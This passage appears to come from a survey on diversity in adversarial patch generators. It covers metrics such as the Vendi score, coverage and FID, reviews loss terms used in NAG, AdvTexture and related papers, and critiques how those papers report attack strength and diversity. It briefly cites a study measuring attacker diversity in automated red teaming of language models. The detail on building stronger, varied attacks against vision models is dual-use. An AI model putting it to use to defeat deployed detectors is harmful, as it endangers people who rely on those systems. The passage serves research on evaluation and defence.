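VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. They add up to 1 and act as the shares of independent designs in the set. The result ranges from 1, when all patches are identical, to n, when all similarities are zero.

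For example, a set of four patches might form two near-identical pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0 across pairs. K/4 then has the eigenvalues 1.9/4 = 0.475 (twice) and 0.1/4 = 0.025 (twice). The entropy is about 0.89, with 0.71 from the two large eigenvalues and 0.18 from the two small ones. Its exponential is 2.44, a little more than two designs because the patches in each pair are not quite identical.

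| Four patches | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Mean distance (1 − similarity) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Similarity 0.99 throughout | 0.9925, 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0025 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Two near-identical pairs | 0.475, 0.475, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.70 | 2.44 |
| Completely dissimilar | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

Friedman and Dieng also show that the Vendi score accounts for correlated features, which mean distance does not. Suppose similarity is 1 if two patches share both colour and shape, 0.5 if they share one of them and 0 if they share neither. Two red daisies and two blue squares have a mean distance of 0.67 and a Vendi score of 2. A red daisy, a red square, a blue daisy and a blue square have the same mean distance but a Vendi score of 2.83.

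The Vendi Score depends on the similarity function, and many small differences can inflate it. If every pair of patches has a similarity of 0.9, the score is 1.42 for 4 patches, 2.18 for 100 and 2.76 for 1,000, even though all the patches are close to one design. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to common and rare designs. The order-2 version, 1/Σλᵢ², gives 1.17, 1.23 and 1.23 for the same three sets, so it depends far less on sample size.

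Some similarity functions also make the score undefined. If patch B has a similarity of 0.9 to both A and C, but A and C have a similarity of 0, the similarity matrix has a negative eigenvalue, which has no real logarithm. SSIM or 1 − LPIPS could produce such a matrix, but inner products of feature vectors cannot.

### Coverage and assigned classes

Other measures use a reference set, such as a collection of photographs or known patches. Draw a ball around each of M reference images, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Coverage is

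(1/M) × (number of reference balls that contain at least one generated image)

Recall reverses the roles by drawing the balls around generated images and counting the reference images inside them. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating adversarial images, uses both measures, with k = 5 and 10,000 samples.

A few stray outputs can raise recall. An isolated noise patch is far from its neighbours, so its ball is large and may contain many reference images that it does not resemble. Coverage avoids this problem because its balls do not depend on the generated images, but it does not measure variety among designs absent from the reference set. A hundred strong, varied abstract patches could score zero against photographs. Coverage is also limited by the number of generated images. An image drawn from the same distribution as the reference set lies in about k balls on average, so with k =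 5, 25 perfectly natural patches would cover at most about 125 of 10,000 photographs, or 1.25%.

Mao and colleagues use a related method that groups real images into bins and counts the bins in which the share of generated images differs significantly. On façade images, adding a distance term to Pix2Pix fixed its near-total collapse, but the number of differing bins fell only from 14.4 to 12.4. This is probably because the bins pool outputs for many building layouts, and those outputs differ even when the latent vector has no effect. Pooling could also hide collapse in a patch generator that takes a seed image or photograph, so a test for collapse should hold that input fixed and vary only the latent vector.

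A trained recogniser can supply categories instead. Average its class probabilities over all patches to get p̄(c), then compute the entropy

H = −Σ p̄(c) log p̄(c)

The Inception Score, an older measure for image generators, uses the entropy of the recogniser's average prediction as its diversity component. This entropy is zero for a hundred visibly different daisies if the recogniser confidently labels them all "daisy". It can also be high for identical patches. If the recogniser assigns 10% to each of ten classes for one ambiguous patch, a hundred copies of that patch have the same entropy as a set divided equally among ten classes. The full Inception Score removes this second error by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions.

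The label a classifier gives an adversarial patch may also reflect the attack instead of the picture. Kazoom and colleagues define one success measure as the share of patches that a separate classifier, shown only the patch, assigns to the target class. If every patch in a set succeeds by this measure, the set has zero class entropy, even if the patches look very different.

### Why FID is not a diversity score

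FID fits one Gaussian distribution to the features of real images and another to those of generated images, and measures the distance between them:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The vectors μ are the average features, the matrices Σ describe their spread, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The first term is large if the generated images differ from real ones on average, and the second is large if their spread differs from that of real images. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)². If that feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the real images, a generator that always makes the average image scores 1. A generator with the right spread but a mean of 1 also scores 1. With a mean of 2 it scores 4, which is far worse than the generator that makes only one image.

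Yang and colleagues found the same reversal with street scenes. A generator that ignored its latent vector had an FID of 48.85 and an LPIPS of 0.00. BicycleGAN, whose outputs did vary, had an LPIPS of 0.16 but a worse FID of 89.42. The first generator still made a different picture for each street layout, so its images were not all the same when pooled across layouts.

This confusion is particularly likely with patch generators. Varied abstract patterns score badly because they are far from natural images, and a few photographic flowers may score better. FID also needs many samples. Its usual features have 2,048 dimensions, but 25 patches vary in at most 24 independent directions, so their estimated spread is mostly an artefact of the sample size. Computing FID between the patches of two attack methods doesn't measure diversity either, because the distance can be large even when each method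 has only one design.

### Diversity inside the victim model

Two patches can look different but exploit the same weakness. A red flower and a blue cartoon, for example, might contain the same fine texture that lowers a detector's confidence. Two nearly identical patches made from one seed image could also produce different wrong labels. A defender who wants varied training material therefore needs to know how the patches affect the victim model as well as how they look.

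For classifiers, a researcher can paste each patch onto the same photographs and compare the wrong labels that different patches cause on each photograph. Pooling the labels across photographs would be misleading, because a single patch may cause different errors on different photographs. Comparing labels doesn't work for targeted patches, which all aim for the same label, or for patches that hide an object and so produce no label.

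Internal activations apply more widely. For each patch, one can average the change that it causes in the victim's features:

u(P) = E[ f(A(P, x)) − f(x) ]

where A pastes the patch onto the photograph x and f returns the activations of a chosen layer. The similarities between these vectors can then go into the Vendi score. The result depends on the layer, and some changes in activation may have no effect on the output.

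Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, come close to this for YOLOv5, a detector from 2020. They generated 25 patches, each starting from the previous one and using a new random sample of photographs. They then pasted the patches at the same location in identical images, extracted features from the detector and plotted them in two dimensions. The points for their patches were more spread out than those for a conventional patch, which they take as evidence that their patches cover more weaknesses.

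The comparison is uneven because the conventional method supplied only one patch, so any spread in its points must come from the photographs. The plotting method, t-SNE, preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, which makes the area covered by a cloud of points hard to interpret. Comparing the Vendi score of the 25 patches with that of patches from 25 separate runs of the conventional method would test the diversity claim.

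### Counting only patches that work

A hundred patches of independent random noise have pairwise similarities close to zero once the average brightness is subtracted, so their Vendi score is almost 100. Yet a noise patch barely reduced detection in the tests by Thys and colleagues. Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting a quality measure alongside the Vendi score, but two separate averages can still mislead, because half of the patches could provide the attack strength and the other half the variety.

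A better rule is to discard every patch that fails a threshold for attack strength or naturalness, and measure diversity among the rest. Suppose a generator produces 60 copies of one daisy patch, 10 other designs, and 30 different noise patterns. The daisy and the 10 other designs are effective and natural, and no two designs or noise patterns are similar. The Vendi score of all 100 patches is 8.6. Discarding the noise lowers it to 2.1, because 60 of the remaining 70 patches are the same daisy.

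*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) applies a similar rule to text attacks on language models. It discards refusals and texts of unsuitable length, measures the average distance between the remaining attacks on each target behaviour, and divides this by the value for the untrained attacker. In one run, the ratio was 0.98 after 9 training updates and 0.64 after 24. The paper counts diversity as reduced only if the attacks still succeed, and it also takes into account the upper end of a confidence interval.

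The choice of thresholds affects the measured diversity. A strict attack threshold may leave only the strongest patch and close variants of it, so a report should give diversity scores at several thresholds. It should also state how many patches were generated and how many passed, since 20 usable designs could come from 50 outputs or from 1,000. Comparisons between generators need equal numbers of passing patches, because the Vendi score can grow with sample size. Attack strength should be tested on new photographs, or patches that succeeded by chance will pass.

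Measured diversity also depends on how the researcher selects the patches. Patches generated from random latent vectors represent what the generator normally produces, unlike twenty patches that the researcher found and chose by hand. A sound report might state, with figures invented here: "Each of five training runs produced 1,000 patches from random latent vectors, and on average 400 passed both thresholds. Random subsets of 200 passing patches had a mean Vendi score of 14, ranging from 11 to 16 across runs." It would also name the thresholds, features and similarity function, and give the formula for the diversity measure, because Su and colleagues found that the same name meant the sum of pairwise distances in one paper and the mean in another.

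Treating pairs of patches as independent makes the error bars on a diversity score too small, because the pairs share patches. A hundred patches form 4,950 pairs, and each patch appears in 99 of them. Resampling patches with replacement adds duplicates, which lowers diversity scores. Repeated training runs are more informative, because the generator may collapse in some runs but not others.

### What recent patch papers report

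Recent papers often discuss collapse or variety, but their numbers usually measure something else:

| Paper | Statement about variety | What its numbers or plots compare |
|---|---|---|
| Kazoom and colleagues | Seed consistency prevents mode collapse | Attack rates |
| Lee and colleagues | Patches cover more weaknesses | Attack rates, generation time and a plot of detector features |
| *The Outline of Deception* | Random latent input avoids mode collapse | Attack rates, and patched signs with clean signs |
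| *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* | Some training sets lack patch diversity | Detector performance after training on patches |

Kazoom and colleagues show example pictures and mention SSIM and LPIPS as measures of realism, but give no values. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean SSIM of 0.929 between traffic signs before and after patching, which measures how little each sign changed. The score would be the same if every latent vector produced an identical patch, so it does not support the paper's statement that random input avoids collapse. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026) also uses SSIM and LPIPS to assess how imperceptible its face patches are.

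*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) infers insufficient diversity from the performance of detectors trained on three patches. This method is closer to what a defender needs to know, but it is indirect, because performance also depends on the training procedure and the detector's capacity to learn. None of the numbers in the table is a distance between patches in the same set, so they can't show whether any of these methods avoided collapse.

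## Experiments with loss terms that reward diversity

Training the same generator with and without a diversity term would show how the term affects attack strength and diversity. Published attack studies rarely make this comparison. The closest experiment varies the term's weight but never sets it to zero, and it tests faint perturbations that cover the whole image rather than patches.

### NAG and the price of a larger weight

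Mopuri and colleagues designed NAG in 2017 to produce many different perturbations, each of which works on most photographs. The generator turns ten random numbers into a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. It has no discriminator, and the victim classifier's weights stay fixed. For a photograph x and two perturbations δ and δ′ from the same batch, the loss is

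L = −log(1 − q) − λ d(f(x + δ), f(x + δ′))

The first part is the attack loss, where q is the probability that the victim still assigns to its original label after the software adds δ. In the second part, f returns the victim's features and d is a distance. Both perturbations go onto the same photograph, so any difference in the features must come from the perturbations. The two parts have equal weight (λ = 1).

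Mopuri and colleagues tried three choices for f (two inner layers and the final class probabilities), with ten training runs each on VGG-F, a small classifier from 2014. The mean fooling rate, the share of photographs whose predicted label changes, was between 93.57% and 94.80% for all three. They chose the class probabilities because, judging by eye, they found the resulting perturbations more varied.

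When the distance is measured between class probabilities, the term rewards perturbations that cause different mistakes, whether or not they look different. The distance is close to 1 when the victim confidently gives two different labels, including when one perturbation fools it and the other fails. The generator can therefore get a high reward by failing half the time. The attack loss discourages this, but less effectively as λ grows.

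NAG's average fooling rates on seven classifiers, all designed by 2015, ranged from 77.57% on VGG-16 to 96.44% on CaffeNet. The standard deviation among 100 random perturbations was below 3 points on every classifier, so few perturbations were much weaker than average. NAG beat an earlier method, which searches for one universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) at a time, on five of the six classifiers with results for both. A generator trained with a diversity term can therefore produce strong attacks. However, NAG also uses a different attack loss from the earlier method, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the diversity term.

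To measure diversity, Mopuri and colleagues added ten NAG perturbations to 50,000 test photographs and counted how many labels were needed to cover 95% of VGG-F's predictions. They counted 257 of 1,000 labels for NAG and 173 for UAP, and credited the diversity term with the difference. But they also show that UAP's perturbations look very similar to one another, so most of its 173 labels must come from differences between the photographs rather than variety in the perturbations.

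A second generator casts more doubt on their explanation. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) used almost the same loss, again with equal weights, but replaced the training photographs with synthetic images that the victim confidently assigns to each class. On VGG-F, the fooling rate was 92.37% and the label count was 212, which they also attributed to the diversity term. The second generator's count differs from UAP's by 39, but it differs by 45 from that of the first generator, which has the same diversity term and weight. Something else, perhaps the training images, therefore affects the count at least as much as the term does. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu introduced the term to avoid a generator "which can only generate a single strong UAP", but neither paper includes a run without it, so neither shows that removing it would produce such a generator.

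NAG's appendix does vary the weight. Mopuri and colleagues trained three generators against ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015:

| Weight λ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers the fooling rate by 2.40 points and adds 62 labels. Raising it again to 10 lowers the rate by another 10.38 points and adds only 33 more labels. Each weight had only one generator, but on VGG-F the fooling rate varied by only about 0.1 points between training runs, so even the 2.40-point drop is probably real.

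The gain in diversity is less certain, because a weaker attack can raise the label count by itself. Photographs that withstand a perturbation keep their original labels, which are varied. For example, a single perturbation might make the victim call every photograph it fools a jigsaw puzzle, while the remaining labels are spread evenly over 1,000 classes. If it fools 90% of photographs, covering 95% of predictions takes about 500 labels. If it fools 80%, it takes about 750, still with only one perturbation. The counts for ResNet-50 are lower than this, so the photographs that withstood the attack must have been concentrated in fewer classes. Still, 24% of all photographs kept their labels at the largest weight and 11% at the smallest, which could account for some of the rise from 253 to 348. Counting only the labels of fooled photographs would remove this error.

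*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) describes NAG's diversity term as a way to increase the fooling rate and the transfer to other classifiers. On ResNet-50, however, the fooling rate fell as the term's weight increased. The term could still help at weights below 0.1, which were not measured, and the three runs did not test transfer. Because no generator can fool more than 100% of photographs, equal weighting cannot have lowered the fooling rate on this classifier by more than 13.36 points.

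The method carries over most easily to patches that only have to cause any wrong label. A researcher can paste two such patches onto the same photograph and reward different outputs, as NAG does. If every patch must produce "toaster", this reward works directly against the attack. It also fails for hiding patches, since two patches that both make a person vanish leave similar outputs, and a larger difference may mean that one has failed. In these cases, the term would need to compare features from an inner layer or from the patches themselves. The loss in attack strength may also differ from NAG's, because a patch must work at many sizes and angles and may have fewer strong alternatives.

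### AdvTexture: sampling and selecting

Hu and colleagues trained a patch generator with an explicit reward for diversity, the information term derived from the KL divergence. They wanted to make AdvTexture, a clothing pattern that fools a detector whichever part of the cloth the camera sees. Their method, TC-EGA, has two stages. The first trains the generator on the attack loss together with a small roughness penalty and the information term. The second freezes the generator and searches for the latent pattern that makes the strongest texture, without the information term.

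They trained on 614 photographs from INRIA, a collection of pedestrian images, and tested on 288 others. The detector was YOLOv2. AP without a patch is again 1 by construction.

| Patch on the person | AP |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 0.963 |
| Sampled from the trained generator | 0.470 |
| Made from the best latent pattern | 0.362 |
| Conventional patch by Thys and colleagues | 0.352 |

The gap between 0.470 and 0.362 comes from sampling a patch at random instead of selecting a strong one. Both patches come from the same generator, trained with the same information term, so the gap doesn't measure how much attack strength is lost by rewarding diversity. Any generator whose patches vary in strength has such a gap. If three equally common patches left APs of 0.36, 0.45 and 0.60, a random sample would average 0.47 and selecting the strongest would give 0.36, whatever loss had produced them.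 Relative to random colours, a sampled patch still achieves 82% of the selected patch's reduction in AP.

Without the information term, the generator might have collapsed onto one strong patch, bringing the sampled AP close to 0.36, or it might equally have settled on a mediocre patch and scored worse than 0.470. Hu and colleagues report no run that would show which. Their supplement contains proofs, more pictures and further tests of the clothes, but no generator trained without the term and no diversity score. Their list of training settings also omits β, the weight on entropy, so a reader can't tell how strongly the term influenced training.

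The gap is weak evidence that the generator had not collapsed completely, since the search could not have found a better patch if every latent vector gave the same one. But a search can reach latent patterns that random sampling would almost never produce, and those could give new textures even if ordinary samples were all alike.

The last two rows of the table differ by only 0.010. The conventional patch's AP changed by more than that when Hu and colleagues retrained it from its published code and measured 0.378. The conventional patch was also tested under easier conditions, because it was always whole and in position, while the generated patches were random crops from a larger texture. When Hu and colleagues tiled the conventional patch and cropped it at random, its AP rose to 0.827.

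For random crops, the generator did much better than direct optimisation. Three textures with directly optimised pixels scored between 0.606 and 0.855, all weaker than an average sample from the generator. The generator's architecture, rather than the information term, may explain the difference. The generator applies the same weights at every position, so it learns one rule for the whole cloth, whereas pixel optimisation has to make each area effective separately.

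The tests with real clothes used only selected patterns. Three people wore a T-shirt with the best texture for YOLOv2, and ASR, averaged over confidence thresholds, was 0.743, against 0.087 for random colours. The same shirt scored 0.000 against Faster R-CNN. A shirt made for Faster R-CNN scored 0.930 against that detector and 0.617 against YOLOv2. Each shirt repeats one local pattern across the cloth, so the second stage discards any variety the first stage produced. It is unknown how well ordinary samples from the generator would work on cloth.

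The paper gives results for sampled patches only on YOLOv2. For YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, it reports results only for the selected textures, with APs of 0.511, 0.419 and 0.492 respectively.

### Diversity terms from image generation

The diversity-sensitive GAN of Yang and colleagues and the mode-seeking GAN of Mao and colleagues use a simpler reward, the ratio of the distance between two generated images to the distance between their latent vectors. Yang and colleagues drop their cap on this ratio when pixel values are bounded, which makes the two methods nearly identical. Neither method needs the second network that the information term requires or the wrong labels that NAG requires. The reward could therefore apply to hiding patches and to patches with a fixed target label.

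Unlike the attack studies, Yang and colleagues tested a weight of zero, but they did so on ordinary images. For their street scenes, adding the term raised LPIPS from 0.00 to 0.12 and lowered FID from 48.85 to 28.80. They also had a separate network label the areas of each generated scene and compared its labels with the map used to generate the scene. Adding the term reduced accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.92. This accuracy is the nearest equivalent to attack strength in their tests, because both measure success by a fixed network's output on the generated image.

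The trade-off may be worse for patches. Real street scenes are varied, so a generator that produces only one version of each doesn't match them, and the diversity term helps correct this. An attack loss has no varied collection to match, so unless several patches tie for strongest, a varied set has to include weaker ones. Attack strength would drop only a little if many patches were nearly as strong as the best one, and a lot if few were. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues tested their term on an attack, so their results don't show which is true of patches.

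Recent work on tuning image generators is closer to the patch problem because the training score, like an attack loss, applies to each image separately. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines generators tuned with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours images with higher scores than others in the same group. The outputs drifted towards similar faces and camera angles. A diversity-aware version kept more variety throughout training, with image quality that the paper describes as comparable. Since the baseline had the same kind of reward, this is some evidence that a generator can gain variety without losing much of its score. However, an image-quality reward may give nearly equal scores to far more different images than an attack loss would.

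*PAPT++* (2026) tunes a generator to produce images that match a text description, for use in training a classifier. With the matching score alone, its pictures of eyeglasses had similar frames, front views and blurred backgrounds. *PAPT++* then added a loss equal to the average similarity between images of the same class, measured with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The new pictures varied in viewpoint, frame shape and lens colour. A patch generator could use the same term, and because DINOv2 is not the victim model, the term could still reward visual differences between two patches that hide a person equally well. But the comparison consists of example pictures, which give little evidence about trade-offs, and an attack could also learn to alter DINOv2's features without changing the visible design.

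### Varied starting points and varied data

Some patch methods are meant to produce diverse patches without a loss term that rewards diversity. *D-UAP* (2023), which attacks the 2020 detector YOLOv4, varies only the patches' starting points. A few initial steps change each patch so that it pushes the detector's outputs in a randomly chosen direction. Training then continues with the usual attack loss. Each patch comes from a separate search without a generator, so ten patches require ten restarts.

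The researchers report that the detector's recall on the INRIA photographs was 8.46% lower with their method than with that of Thys and colleagues. Diversity appears to strengthen the attack here, because a wider range of starting points may lead to a better local minimum. But some of the advantage may come from stopping the older method early. Both methods trained for 600 rounds, while the researchers put the older method's convergence at about 700 and their own at 300 to 400 for nine of the ten restarts. If the reported patch was the best of the ten, selection would also have helped, as it did for Hu and colleagues.

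*D-UAP* measures diversity by the spread of loss values over 100 restarts, and it uses four initial steps because the spread was widest there. This is an unreliable measure of whether the ten patches differ, since unrelated designs can have the same loss, and two versions of one design can have different losses if one is less finished. A wide spread may even be undesirable in a final set, because it means that some patches are much weaker than others. Comparing the ten finished patches with ten from ordinary random starts, at equal strength, would show whether the method produces more designs.

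More recent patch methods also rely on varied inputs. Kazoom and colleagues use seed patches. Lee and colleagues use changing samples of photographs because, they reason, a patch trained on one fixed set becomes biased towards particular weaknesses. Neither method has a loss term that compares patches with one another, so neither group reports attack strength with and without one.

### How large the measured cost is

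None of these experiments measures how much a diversity term weakens patches. The best available figures are for faint perturbations on one classifier from 2015. Moving from a small diversity weight to an equal one lowered the fooling rate by 2.4 points, and a weight ten times larger lowered it by another 10.4. These results suggest that moderate diversity can be added with little loss of attack strength and that forcing more of it weakens the attack substantially, but they rest on three generators and a label count that rises when the attack fails. Dong and colleagues found nearly equal strength for their learned distribution and repeated PGD runs, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding spread either, because the two are different attacks.

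The generator of Hu and colleagues would suit the missing test. It could be trained several times with the information term at zero and several times at a few other weights. If the sampled AP fell from 0.470 to about 0.36 without the term, diversity would be weakening the attack on YOLOv2 by about 0.11 AP. If AP stayed near 0.47 while the patches became alike, the term would be adding variety with almost no loss of attack strength. If the patches remained varied without the term, this generator would not need it.

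## Experiments with naturalness and consistency losses in trained generators

Naturalness and consistency losses can change a patch's attack strength and naturalness, but they score one patch at a time, so they cannot ensure that the patches in a set differ. A few studies have generated patches with and without these losses.

### What each loss constrains

Five losses recur in this work. The patch that would score best on each one shows how much the loss leaves open:

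| Loss | What it compares | Patch with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Each pixel with its neighbours | A square of one flat colour |
| Seed consistency | Pixels of the patch and of a seed image | The seed itself |
| Perceptual loss | A fixed network's features for the patch and for the seed | The seed, or any image with the same features |
| Class consistency | A separate classifier's output for the patch and an intended class | Any image that the classifier assigns to that class with certainty |
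| Discriminator loss | The patch and a collection of real images | Any image that the discriminator takes for real |

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it removes speckle, which a distant camera would lose anyway, but does not make the patch look like anything in particular. For a generator G and a seed image S, seed consistency and perceptual loss are

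‖G(S) − S‖² and ‖φ(G(S)) − φ(S)‖²

where φ extracts features with a network such as VGG16. Small shifts usually change features less than pixels, so the perceptual loss gives the generator more freedom to rearrange details. Class consistency is a cross-entropy,

−log C′(c | P)

where C′(c | P) is the probability that a separate classifier C′ gives to the intended class c when it receives only the patch P.

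A discriminator's effect depends on its input. AdvGAN, the generator of faint perturbations in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), passes the whole altered picture to its discriminator, which therefore penalises anything out of place in the scene. PS-GAN passes only the patch, so its discriminator rewards patches that look natural, whether or not they match the scene.

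### When the intended class is not the target

Class consistency can work against a targeted attack. For example, a patch might need to look like a crane while making the victim model predict "pufferfish". If one classifier scored both goals from the patch alone, a probability of p for pufferfish would leave at most 1 − p for crane. With equal weights, the total loss −log p − log(1 − p) is lowest at p = 0.5, where the attack is unreliable and the patch doesn't clearly look like a crane.

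In practice the two goals are less directly opposed, because the victim receives a small patch inside a scene, while C′ receives the patch alone, enlarged. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) describes a patch that seems to exploit this difference. The researchers attacked ResNet-50 with patches made by altering the internal activations of BigGAN, a pretrained generator. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" plainly showed a crane, and ResNet-50 classified it as one when given the patch as a full image. But the patch's colours and patterning also resembled a pufferfish, and the researchers suspect that shrinking it hides the finer, crane-like details first.

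They had not asked for a crane. Their loss for keeping the patch in disguise is

λ₁ TV(P) + λ₂ L_D(P) + λ₃ H(C′(P)) + λ₄ log C′(t | P)

where TV is total variation, L_D is the discriminator loss and t is the target class. H is the entropy of the classifier's output for this one patch, and it is low when C′ is confident of some class, whichever that is. The last term penalises a patch that looks like the target. Training is therefore free to choose the disguise that costs the attack least, whereas a fixed class c might be one of the most costly.

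The choice of C′ also matters, because an ordinary classifier may share the victim's weaknesses and accept a patch for a pattern that no person would recognise as a crane. Casper and colleagues used versions of ResNet-50 made robust to small perturbations and found the resulting patches easier to interpret. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) used people instead of a classifier to confirm the class of its generated images, which is safer but too slow for a training loop.

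The conflict largely disappears if the intended class is the target class. In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) trained a generator on the attack loss alone, and its patches resembled abstract versions of the target objects in striking colours. But a patch that depicts its target arguably doesn't disguise the attack. The conflict is also milder for a hiding patch, since a detector can draw a box labelled "dog" around the patch and still miss the person wearing it.

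To see what each loss term contributed, Casper and colleagues compared the full loss with six reduced versions, keeping the random transformations, total variation and type of starting image the same. For each version, they made patches for random target classes until 250 passed a disguise test, which required that ResNet-50 not assign the target class to the patch alone. They then pasted each patch onto 100 photographs and averaged the victim's confidence in the target class. Optimising pixels directly, without the generator or the disguise terms, gave the weakest attacks of the seven versions and the third-lowest pass rate. Some of the other versions showed a trade-off between attack strength and disguise. The full loss and the version without a discriminator produced the most realistic patches, judged by how confidently another classifier labelled them, so the discriminator seems to have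 added little to the other terms.

The poor result for pixel optimisation is surprising, because the method beat both GAN designs in the tests by Pavlitskaya and colleagues. The disguise test may explain part of the difference, because it discards patches that ResNet-50 classifies as the target even on their own, and these probably include the strongest pixel patches.

### The ablation in *Seeing Isn't Believing*

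For a trained generator, the most detailed comparison of losses comes from Kazoom and colleagues, who tested every combination of attack loss, seed consistency and perceptual loss. Each cell gives ASR and then target-class success, in per cent:

| Losses in training | Patch at centre | Random position | Position from heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 75.62 / 72.48 | 74.35 / 70.19 | 73.84 / 71.55 |
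| Seed | 40.17 / 15.23 | 35.54 / 14.87 | 42.26 / 18.14 |
| Perceptual | 45.28 / 20.37 | 38.46 / 12.18 | 47.93 / 21.57 |
| Attack + seed | 74.85 / 73.92 | 72.14 / 70.68 | 75.73 / 74.11 |
| Attack + perceptual | 75.44 / 74.32 | 73.61 / 72.48 | 74.92 / 75.21 |
| Seed + perceptual | 52.13 / 25.47 | 48.02 / 22.36 | 55.67 / 29.08 |
| All three | 99.89 / 99.88 | 97.91 / 97.91 | 99.99 / 99.98 |

Adding either consistency loss alone to the attack loss changes ASR by at most 2.2 points, while adding both raises it by about 24 to 26 points. Kazoom and colleagues conclude that the three losses are highly complementary, and these figures suggest that making patches more natural would not reduce attack strength.

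The last row is doubtful. The ablation does not name its victim model or patch size, but its clean accuracy of 77.90% and its figures for heat-map placement match, to the second decimal, the paper's main results for the 2020 model ViT-B/16 with patches of 64 × 64 pixels. The main results give different figures for the other two placements, 79.89 / 53.88 at the centre and 87.91 / 57.91 at random positions. If those are the correct figures for the full loss, adding the consistency losses lowers target-class success from 72.48% to 53.88% at the centre and from 70.19% to 57.91% at random positions. The large gain would then occur only with heat-map placement.

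The rows without an attack loss are also odd. Seed consistency, perceptual loss and their sum are all minimised by returning the seed unchanged. Kazoom and colleagues use a U-Net, whose skip connections carry fine detail from input to output, so copying should be easy. Yet ASR with heat-map placement ranges from 42.26% to 55.67% across the three settings. These runs should all produce the same patch, so the 13-point spread suggests that something other than the choice of loss is affecting the results. The table reports no repeated runs, so the size of this effect can't be estimated properly.

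Neither consistency loss includes the target class, so the target-class success of 12% to 29% in these rows also needs explaining. The seed may have depicted that class, but when Casper and colleagues pasted real pictures of the target class onto photographs, in patches slightly smaller than these, ResNet-50's mean confidence in it was only 0.0024.

The extra losses are meant to make patches realistic, which Kazoom and colleagues define as at least eight of ten people judging that a patch blends naturally into the scene. They state that training with both consistency losses meets this standard but do not report how many patches people rated, how many passed or how the other six settings did. The ablation therefore has no realism score and, as noted earlier, no diversity score.

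### How an added loss could strengthen an attack

Let A be the attack loss on the training photographs and N the added loss, and suppose that training finds the generator with the lowest possible A + λN. Take two weights, λ₁ < λ₂, and mark the losses of the two resulting generators with 1 and 2. Each generator is the best for its own weight, so

A₁ + λ₁N₁ ≤ A₂ + λ₁N₂

A₂ + λ₂N₂ ≤ A₁ + λ₂N₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives N₂ ≤ N₁, and the first line then gives A₁ ≤ A₂. With perfect training, a larger weight on naturalness can therefore only weaken the attack or leave it unchanged. A gain of 26 points must come from imperfect training, from a difference between training and test conditions, or from the difference between the attack loss and ASR.

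Imperfect training is the most likely source. Generators often end in a function such as tanh, which squeezes every pixel into a fixed range. When a pixel is almost pure black or white, tanh is nearly flat, so the gradient nearly vanishes and the optimiser can hardly change that pixel. A seed-consistency loss keeps pixels near ordinary values from the start, which could prevent this. It would also give a new generator a clear training signal before training on the attack loss has produced any useful pattern.

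If this is what happened, the 75% reflects a poorly trained baseline, not the limit of the attack loss. Gittings and colleagues ran the 2017 method of Brown and colleagues, which has no consistency loss, against three classifiers from 2016 or earlier. With patches covering 10% of the picture, the classifiers gave the target label to between 88.0% and 91.0% of pictures. Kazoom and colleagues list the same method at 20.91%, with patches covering about 8%. The attacked models differ, but the gap is so large that the weak baselines are hard to trust.

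ASR can also rise while the attack loss gets worse. Suppose one patch gives the target class probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.45 and 0.45 on four photographs, and the attack fails on the last two because the original label has a probability of 0.50. The mean attack loss is 0.40 and the ASR is 50%. A second patch that gives the target class 0.60 on every photograph has a worse loss of 0.51 but an ASR of 100%. An added loss might move a patch from the first pattern towards the second if it stops the optimiser from raising the target probability further on photographs where the attack already succeeds, though this would rarely explain a 26-point rise in ASR.

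Another possible explanation is that the consistency losses help a patch work on a network that wasn't used in training. An unrestricted patch can depend on quirks of one network, but the losses may force it to use features that many networks share. Kazoom and colleagues describe their method as black-box, meaning that the attacker can't access the victim network's gradients, but their attack loss needs the gradient of some network's target probability. The only stand-in they name for the victim is a ResNet-50, which they use to compute the heat map. If it also supplied the gradients, their ablation measures transfer to another network, and better transfer could explain some of the gain.

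### A natural-looking patch against an unseen network

The result for transfer was the opposite in the one study that tested it directly. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) attacked systems that match pictures of a person across cameras. Such a system turns each picture into a list of features and ranks a gallery of pictures by similarity to the query. A query's average precision is high when other pictures of the same person rank near the top, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries.

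Their generator takes a picture of the wearer and produces a patch in a single pass. For evasion, the attack loss is the similarity between the features of the patched picture and those of the original. They trained the generator against OSNet, a compact re-identification network from 2019, and also tested it on a ResNet-50 that they had not used in training. Both networks had been trained on the same set of pedestrian pictures.

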